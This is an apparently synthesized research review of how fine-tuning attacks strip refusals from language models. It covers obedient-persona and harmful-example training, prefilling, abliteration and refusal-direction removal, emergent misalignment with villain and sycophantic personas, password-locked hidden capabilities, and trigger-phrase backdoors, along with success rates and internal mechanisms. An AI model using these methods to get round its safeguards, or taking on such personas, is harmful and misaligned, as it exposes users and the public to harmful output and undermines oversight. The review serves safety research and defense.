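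Qi, Panda and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing Llama 2 before and after Meta's post-training. The pretrained model fulfilled 68.6% of harmful requests, and the chat model fulfilled none. When the researchers started the pretrained model's answers with a few words of refusal, its rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. The chat model's weights had not changed, so it still had the ability to produce harmful content, and much depended on how its answer began.

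This also helps explain why the attack works so quickly. A refusal-trained model gives very low probabilities to the first few tokens of a compliant answer. During fine-tuning on such answers, the loss and therefore the gradient are largest at those tokens, so the first steps change their probabilities most.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test, using models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. They trained capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because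 a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, much as training on a few harmful examples makes models comply with unrelated harmful requests.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out a limit of the analogy themselves. They knew the abilities were present because they had hidden them. When fine-tuning undoes refusal training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches it again.

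A small amount of data can also largely restore refusals. Zhang and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals and trained them for several epochs on one example of a refusal. This cut the harmful-example attack's success rate from 95.5% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, slightly below each model's rate before the attack. The choice of example mattered only moderately. On Llama 2, 14 different refusals, tried one at a time, reduced the rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 16.4%. One example could hardly have taught a model to recognise harmful requests across so many subjects, so the attack probably had not erased that ability. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also notes that a model that complies may still hold the information that a request is harmful.

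Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the gradient. They split the gradient that a refusal example produces for each weight matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength. The strongest 20, out of thousands possible, accounted for 86% to 95% of the total, depending on the model. They conclude that refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, so one example can correct it. But the method partly guarantees this result, because the gradient from a single text cannot contain more patterns than the text has tokens, and theirs was only a sentence or two long. Their comparison with 256 other refusal examples is more informative. The single examples' patterns overlapped with those of the whole set by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this measure can also be high simply because a large set covers many directions.

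Image generators offer a partial counterexample. Russinovich and colleagues applied their method to a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers had trained to avoid unsafe pictures, using only prompts from the sexual category. The share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. They suggest, but did not test, that the image model had never learned some of the unsafe content well, so the training had less to bring out.

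## What changes inside a model whose identity has been retrained?

Fine-tuning on the obedient persona seems to leave a model able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and to change mainly how its answers begin. Most of the evidence comes from *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which compares the inner workings of Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after two fine-tuning attacks. Papers on newer models support much of this, but they contradict one finding and raise doubts about what some of the measurements detect.

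### Three stages of a refusal

Leong and colleagues divide refusal into three stages. The model has to detect that a request is harmful and pass that information on in a form that can affect the answer. It then has to open the answer in a refusing tone, such as with "Sorry", and finish the refusal without drifting into the harmful content. An attack could break any of these stages, and the user would see much the same result.

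One attack trained the model on Qi and colleagues' ten persona examples. The other trained it on ten harmful requests from AdvBench, with answers from a model without refusal training. GPT-4 gave both resulting versions an average harm score of about 4.5 out of 5, up from nearly 1 before the attacks, and about three quarters of their answers scored 5. Because the two attacks did similar damage, differences inside the two versions are unlikely to be due only to one attack being stronger.

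Leong and colleagues also tested the models without the system prompts used in training, and the harmfulness of both models barely changed. This counts against the idea that the persona examples teach a model to comply only when it sees the persona prompt, at least for Llama 2. But they report the result in one sentence without figures, and their wording could also mean that they left the prompts out of training, in which case the model had no such cue to learn.

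### Tracing the harm signal

Llama-2-7b-Chat processes text in 32 layers. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, and each layer changes these numbers by adding its output to them. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final input token's list to score every token it could write next.

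Leong and colleagues used activation patching to find where in this process the information about harm travels. They wrote 55 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless version that differed in as few words as possible. (A request for a ransom note and one for a thank-you note would make such a pair.) They ran the model on both requests, copied the activations at one token and one layer from the harmful run into the harmless run, and let the model finish its calculation. If it then leaned towards "Sorry" instead of "Sure", the copied activations must have carried information that leads to refusal.

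Doing this for every token and layer showed that information about the harmful words reached the start of the user's end-of-turn marker at around layer 10 and the final input token at around layer 14. Later layers turned that information into a refusal.

They then built a probe, a simple formula that reads a property off the activations. For each layer $\ell$, it starts from the difference between the average activations on $n$ harmful requests and on $n$ harmless ones:

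$$d^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x^{\ell}_{\text{harmful},i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x^{\ell}_{\text{harmless},i}, \qquad p^{\ell}(x) = \sigma\!\left(d^{\ell}\cdot x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the activations at the final token of the input. The probe rescales $d$, multiplies each of its entries by the matching entry of $x$, and adds up the products. The logistic function $\sigma$ then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

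Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $d$ is (2, 0), and the sums are 6 and 2. If fine-tuning shifts the activations for every request by (0, 5), the sums don't change, because the shift is at right angles to $d$. If it shifts only the activations for harmful requests by (−2, 0), both sums are 2 and the probe can no longer separate the two kinds of request.

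Leong and colleagues calculated the probes on the original model, using half of a set of 110 harmful and 110 harmless requests, and tested them on the other half and on a separate collection. In the original model, the probes separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 onward. In the model trained on harmful examples, they worked until about layer 19 and then became much less accurate. In the identity-trained model, they were almost exactly as accurate as in the original.

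Training on harmful examples moved the activations much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, whereas training on the persona moved them about the same distance for both. Leong and colleagues conclude that identity training shifts the activations at right angles to the harm direction, like the shift of (0, 5) above.

The distances alone can't establish this, since an equal shift along the harm direction would look the same. The probe results are better evidence because one of the two accuracy measures depends on a fixed cutoff, and a large shift along the harm direction should have lowered that measure.

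The drop after layer 19 is harder to interpret because the probes come from the original model. It shows that training on harmful examples moved the signal away from where it was in that model, but the information could still be present in another form.

### How the answer begins

If the identity-trained model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the change must come later in its processing. Leong and colleagues compared scores before and after each attack for the tokens that the models most often favoured as the first word of an answer.

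| Change in score | Harmful examples | Persona examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Average of the lowered tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of the raised tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

These scores affect probability exponentially, so a drop of 5.1 makes "Sorry" about 164 times less likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. Persona training also raised the score of the first word of its fixed sentence of agreement by 8.6. Together, the two changes multiply the odds of agreeing rather than apologising by about 890,000.

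They used the logit lens to find which layers were responsible. A model normally converts activations into token scores only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an inner layer's output to show which tokens that layer makes more or less likely.

Under both attacks, the MLP in the last layer changed most. It strongly raised the scores of agreeing openings and had little effect on refusing ones. Attention in the layers above 23 also shifted towards agreement. Only fine-tuning on the harmful examples made the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 lower the scores of refusing words. The harm signal had faded in about the same layers.

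Persona training therefore seems to leave much of the mechanism for refusal in place and to outweigh it with a stronger preference for agreement near the end. "Sorry" still lost 5.1 points, so the training does change that mechanism somewhat.

### Is refusal only a few tokens deep?

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a general explanation in June 2024, a month after Leong and colleagues' paper. They argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest close to what the pretrained model would write. The openings varied little. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% with a single phrase.

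They tested the idea by taking a harmful answer to each request and comparing, token by token, how the chat model and its pretrained version would continue it. The measure they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the $k$-th token of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

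where $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before the $k$-th. If the two models agree completely, $D_k$ is zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.98 and the pretrained model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.16. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, it is about 0.005. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

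Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to learn more than how to open with a refusal. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of the first token alone. Example answers written by people don't normally give half of a harmful explanation and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, hardly any harmful continuations are left to penalise.

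Qi, Panda and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse partway through an answer would help. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, with many of the answers starting harmfully and then switching to a refusal. When they started the model's answer with the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful one, it produced harmful content in 2.8% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% to 57.0% before this training.

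Fine-tuning attacks still worked on this model, but less often. The identity-shifting attack succeeded on 53.9% of requests, down from 79.5%, and the harmful-example attack on 55.2%, down from 88.9%. Either these attacks change more than the opening of a response, or they also undo the deeper training. But the identity-shifting attack relies heavily on the opening, since a training loss that keeps the first few tokens close to the original model's cut its success rate to 8.1%.

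### Starting a retrained model on a refusal

If an attack changes only the first few tokens of a response, the attacked model should still refuse when given the start of a refusal. Leong and colleagues tested this by cutting off the original Llama 2's refusals at different lengths and having the attacked models continue them. They evaluated the results with a safety classifier.

Even when their answers began with a refusal of up to 50 tokens, the attacked models still produced about half as many unsafe answers as they did without one. The identity-trained model generally did worse than the one trained on harmful examples. Adding Llama 2's standard safety prompt helped only slightly. These results fit poorly with the first-tokens account, which does not obviously predict that ten harmless examples would damage a model's ability to finish a refusal.

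Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, got nearly the opposite result on newer models. They trained on 5,000 examples of ordinary tasks in the obedient persona's voice, and separately on 5,000 harmful examples. To see what each kind of training had changed, they split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{refusal first})\,P(\text{refusal first}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no refusal first})\,P(\text{no refusal first})$$

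They estimated the conditional probabilities by fixing how the answer began. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| | Original | Persona examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers overall | 8.7% | 73% | 96% |
| Answers that open with a refusal | 90.67% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Harmful after a refusing opening | 3.67% | 5% | 78% |
| Harmful after another opening | 87% | 87.3% | 97.3% |

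Persona training made refusing openings much rarer but barely changed the probability of a harmful answer after either kind of opening. For the persona, these figures give 0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827, or about 73%, which matches the overall rate. For this model, then, the first-tokens account describes the identity-shifting attack very well, but it describes the harmful-example attack poorly because the model trained on harmful examples usually gave a harmful answer even after an apology.

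The contrast also held on two other models from 2023 and 2024. When the response began with a refusal, the persona-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 14% and 17% of requests, while the versions trained on harmful examples did so for 87% and 93%. A plausible reason is that harmful examples train the model on every token of a harmful answer. The persona examples contain no harmful answers, so they give the model no direct practice in continuing one.

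It is unclear why Leong and colleagues found the reverse. They used an older model, longer refusals and a different judge. They also trained repeatedly on ten examples, half of them self-introductions, instead of making one pass through thousands of tasks. A model that has overlearned a few sentences of agreement may return to them even after it starts to refuse, but nobody has tested this. Kazdan and colleagues covered three models, so their result is the better guide to newer ones.

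*GradShield* (2026) adds a little evidence that harmful examples do more than suppress one particular word. In one attack it reports, every harmful answer began with "I", as many refusals do, yet without a defence the attack's success rate still rose from 4% to 100%. The answers differed from a refusal right after that word, so this result doesn't rule out an effect that spans the first few tokens.

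### The refusal direction

The first-tokens account describes a model's output. Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal cause of refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found that one direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses.

They found the direction $r$ in much the same way as Leong and colleagues built their probe, by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, at tokens that follow the request. After scaling $r$ to length one, which gives $\hat r$, they could change the activations $h$ in two ways:

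$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha\,\hat r$$

The first formula removes the part of the activations along the direction $\hat r$, and the model then answers harmful requests. The second adds $\hat r$ multiplied by a chosen amount $\alpha$, and the model then refuses harmless requests. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 4) and adding with an $\alpha$ of 2 gives (5, 4). Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a check in which both operations had the intended effects on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the basic result holds for these models from 2024 and 2025.

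A single direction is a simplification, though. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled other kinds, such as refusals because the model lacks an ability. Pushing activations along any of these directions had a similar effect on how much the model refused. The paper attributes this to a core that all kinds of refusal share, with further components that affect the style.

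Ordinary fine-tuning also moves the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recalculated the direction at several points during training on everyday instructions and measured its angle to the original. In all three models, the direction drifted most during early training, and it drifted strongly in the deeper layers. This drift might help explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, but the paper offers that only as a guess, and the drift could be a side effect of other changes.

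### Harm or refusal?

The harm probe closely resembles the refusal direction, which is a problem for Leong and colleagues' interpretation. The original Llama 2 refuses almost all harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request could reflect the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by examining harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token before the answer, after the marker that closes the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model refused.

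In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the two signals. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the models' answer from no to yes. The models generally still answered no when pushed along the refusal direction, although the same push made them refuse ordinary requests.

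Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed the harm signal. Leong and colleagues, by contrast, saw the signal fade after layer 19 after training on harmful examples, but they measured it at the final token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues mostly found a signal for refusal instead of harm. Training on harmful examples may therefore have weakened the decision to refuse while leaving the recognition of harm intact earlier in the prompt. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single example of a refusal can largely restore a model's refusals.

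The result for identity training is harder to reconcile with the others. At a position where activations usually reflect what a model is about to do, the identity-trained Llama 2 looked almost the same as the original model, which refuses, yet it complied. Logit lens results suggest this may be because the preference for agreement comes largely from the last few layers. *HARC* (2026) provides some indirect support, since it found that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers, and it saw a similar structure in five model families. It did not study the obedient persona, so the evidence about the harm signal under that attack still comes from Llama 2 alone.

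A harm signal may also be less informative than it seems. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined 15 chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, and confirmed that the two positions carry different information. They then reworded harmful and harmless requests and used the activations to try to tell them apart. In every model, a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the prompt ranked the requests better than Zhao and colleagues' original method.

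Readings taken just before the answer did better, catching 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But these readings largely tracked whether each model would refuse, so they would be a poor way to catch harmful requests that a model has no tendency to refuse.

Leong and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, and the two sets differed in subject and wording. A probe could have separated many of the requests by vocabulary alone, and nothing in persona training should stop a model from encoding vocabulary. Their result shows that the identity-trained model still processes the two sets differently, but it is weaker evidence that the model still represents harm itself.

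## Does the model take on a whole new character?

Fine-tuning on the obedient persona could build a character the model had never represented, make a character from pretraining more likely to appear, or only remove the model's tendency to refuse. Any of these would raise the harmfulness rate, so researchers have to look at what else changes to tell them apart. Most of their tests used malicious or flattering personas instead of the obedient one. The results suggest that fine-tuning mainly draws on characters the model already has, though the resulting character is often inconsistent. For the obedient persona, a loss of refusals still explains much of what researchers have measured.

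### What the persona selection model predicts

Marks and colleagues use the term "persona selection model" for the idea that post-training selects the assistant from characters learned in pretraining. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, even in situations the example doesn't cover.

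On this account, the reason for an answer matters as much as its content. Someone who puts security holes in a program without mentioning them is probably malicious or incompetent, but someone who does so at the user's request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code no longer causes emergent misalignment when the requests in the training data explicitly ask for such code. Adding such explicit requests is called inoculation prompting.

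On this account, a model trained on Qi and colleagues' ten examples should take on the character of a servant rather than a villain. Obedient butlers and genies in fiction may do harm when ordered to without wanting to. The model should therefore fulfil harmful requests but still behave decently when nobody asks for harm.

A model that had only stopped refusing would do the same, so the two explanations differ only in the side effects they predict. For example, a model with a servile character should also defer to a user's mistaken opinions, but there is no reason to expect that from a model that had only stopped refusing. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on the obedient agent.

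Half of the ten examples are self-descriptions, and training on self-descriptions alone can change behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no German answers, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Training on a promise of obedience might work the same way. But the model gave its German answers when the prompt named Pangolin, so the experiment is also compatible with an obedient persona that appears only when a prompt calls for it.

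Some evidence from inside models suggests that the default assistant comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how strongly a model presents itself as an AI assistant. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The same direction exists in the models before post-training, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. However, Marks and colleagues caution that representations learned from scratch in post-training may be harder to interpret, so researchers may mostly find those reused from pretraining.

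### How narrow training can produce a villain

The best-studied change of character is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o after training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers better aligned with human values.

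| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The models trained on secure code show that simply fine-tuning on code caused none of the drop in the GPT models and less than half of it in the Qwen models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice or insecure code. They then pushed the original model's activations along each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

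The strongest of the ten features was one that Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned these characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened them because a villain or a satirist is more likely to give bad advice.

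The toxic persona feature was also highly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as DAN. These results link the feature to the role-play prompts that inspired the obedient agent, but only indirectly, because none of their training sets contained an obedient persona.

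The pattern is similar in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreak personas, role-play and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and for being an AI assistant became less active. Strengthening one jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any fine-tuning run did.

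That case was exceptional, since only about a fifth of the features selected as promising produced any misalignment. Randomly chosen features produced it even less often. Their highest rates averaged at most 0.2% on the three models tested, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

These features come from comparing models after misaligned training, so they might be an effect of that training rather than the cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting persona directions before the model is misaligned. It finds that later misaligned training uses the same directions.

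Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Perhaps a model has to learn that the assistant behaves like a villain, not just that villains exist. The language model's phrasing might also explain the difference.

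A little good data can undo much of the change. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o version that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. Such a quick recovery makes more sense if the first training strengthened an existing character than if it built a new one. However, on a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

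### An obedient model is not necessarily malicious

OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o that is close to purely obedient. Its developers removed the refusals from its post-training data and rewarded it for answering every query. Wang and colleagues gave this "helpful-only" model the same test as their misaligned models, and 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. The misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous suggestions to vulnerable users, and the model was not malicious in general.

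Training a helpful-only version of GPT-4o on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o, so refusal training neither prevented nor caused the misalignment. With reinforcement learning, however, a helpful-only version of the reasoning model o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. A model without refusals doesn't start out malicious, but it may be easier to make malicious by some methods.

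*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B unsafe. The first was fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded the model's own answers for breaking a safety policy. The third was abliteration. The resulting models all scored between about 4.5 and 5 out of 5 for harmful compliance, but they differed in almost every other respect.

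Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the models could still recognise harm by showing them harmful requests and asking whether each one broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. Models trained with reinforcement learning answered about as accurately as the originals, yet they complied with the same requests. Models trained on harmful examples answered far less accurately. Abliteration left Llama's accuracy nearly unchanged and lowered Qwen's.

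They also told each model to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. For the versions trained with reinforcement learning, this cut the harm score from 4.99 to 1.53 on Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 on Llama. For those trained on harmful examples, the score barely changed, going from 4.54 to 4.29 on Qwen and from 4.83 to 4.78 on Llama.

The side effects on ordinary tests followed the same lines:

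| Test | Model | Original | Harmful examples | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 9.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 0.7% | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.4% | 34.8% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 45.9% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
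| | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 55.1% | 72.7% | 68.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.9% |

Personality questionnaires, including one on traits such as narcissism, also showed the largest shifts after training on harmful examples. Reinforcement learning also visibly worsened Llama's performance, especially on truthfulness and moral judgement, so it did more than remove refusals in that model.

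The models trained on harmful examples are poor evidence of a malicious character because they had lost much of their general ability. A model that solves only 0.7% of school mathematics problems may misjudge harmful requests simply because it can no longer follow the test's instructions. Many harmful-example attacks damage general ability far less.

Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair each model by restoring its original refusal direction. This largely worked after abliteration and partly after reinforcement learning, but had almost no effect after training on harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues, however, restored the refusals of similarly attacked models by training them on a single refusal. The damage from harmful examples may therefore be reversible, even though restoring the refusal direction didn't reverse it.

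The comparison did not include an identity-shifting attack. The obedient Llama 2 probably resembles the models trained with reinforcement learning more than those trained on harmful examples, because its harm signal stayed largely intact. Both it and the reinforcement learning models seem to process a harmful request much as they did before fine-tuning, and then comply. If so, an obedient agent might also stop complying with harmful requests when told to consider safety first, which would be consistent with its promise to follow instructions.

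### Training a character on purpose

Developers deliberately shape their assistants' characters. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, and that by 2024 the company had made character training an explicit stage of its post-training. An attacker can use the same kind of training to give the assistant worse traits.

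In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to take on different characters. They took 6,000 ordinary questions on each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, or a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. Each fine-tuned model learned one character from one subject.

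The characters also appeared in answers on subjects left out of the training. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the sycophantic and hallucinating characters scored much higher than the evil one. Training on the evil character barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, so the model had not simply become worse at answering.

Su and colleagues then gave the models 100 malicious requests framed to suit each character. They counted an answer only if it contained something usable, such as working code or step-by-step instructions.

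| Character | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 14B before | Qwen2.5 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The sycophantic character is the closest to the obedient agent, and it had the lowest rates. Those rates are still striking, because its training answers only flatter people who ask about things like sore ankles. A model seems able to learn to put the user's wishes above its refusals without seeing a harmful request in training.

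The hallucinating character had higher rates even though it is neither malicious nor especially obedient, which is hard to explain by motives. Training on any strong departure from the usual assistant may weaken refusals. The table also has no version fine-tuned on correct advice, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself.

In another experiment, which serves as a partial control, Su and colleagues trained each model on 500 in-character examples marked with a trigger phrase and 500 ordinary answers without it. With the trigger, the sycophantic version of Llama gave usable harmful answers to 58% of requests, and the sycophantic version of Qwen to 44%. Both refused 96% of requests when the trigger was absent, so fine-tuning alone had not broken these models' refusals.

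Su and colleagues also argue that training on a character causes far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect in their experiments. But in Vetter and colleagues' tests, training on subtly harmful medical advice made 22.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers misaligned. The two studies used different advice, questions and judges, so the size of the gap may not hold in general.

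Researchers can find out which traits a model has by measuring persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. The method averages the model's activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. Chen and colleagues found that prompts and fine-tuning shift a model along the same vectors, which suggests that both create personas partly through the same mechanisms.

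In Su and colleagues' evil models, activity along the evil vector was much higher in successful attacks than in failed direct requests. They point out that this is only a correlation. The activity might be high because the model is already writing something evil.

### How far a trained trait spreads

A character should affect every subject, but a narrow habit might not. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far sycophancy and unsafe advice spread in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained many versions of each model on a single subject, such as medicine or law, and measured how often each trait appeared on that subject and on others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

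$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, a trait that appears in 84% of answers on the trained subject should appear in 50% of answers on the other subject. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the two rates are equal.

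Sycophancy was nearly as common in other subjects as in the one where the model had learned it. A model that had learned to flatter people about legal questions, for example, also flattered them about sport or money. Unsafe advice spread less, by an amount that depended on the subjects. The relationship also predicted results fairly well for a model left out of the calculation, especially for sycophancy, where it typically explained 94% of the variation, compared with 67% for unsafe advice.

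If obedience spreads like sycophancy, fine-tuning on ten examples about everyday tasks could easily change how a model responds to requests about malware. But a behavior's spread to nearly every subject doesn't prove that the model has a new character. A fixed habit, such as starting every answer with praise or agreement, would spread just as well because it doesn't depend on the subject.

A second result makes the habit explanation more plausible. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less than when they trained only the first three, but sycophancy spread almost completely in both cases. Changes close to a model's output can therefore be enough to create a general habit of pleasing the user. In the identity-trained Llama 2, much of the preference for agreement also came from the last few layers.

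### Does the new character hold together?

A person asked the same question twice should give compatible answers, and so should a consistent character. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 clear questions to several models 20 times each. A judge model sorted the 20 answers into groups that contradicted one another. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the inconsistency is

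$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

and $e^H$ gives the effective number of positions the model takes. Twenty compatible answers give 1, and an even split between two positions gives 2.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. The narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were less consistent, taking about 1.1 to 2.3 times as many. When asked who it was, the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original took the same position all 20 times. The insecure-code version also scored 16 percentage points lower on school mathematics, so some of its inconsistency may come from general damage.

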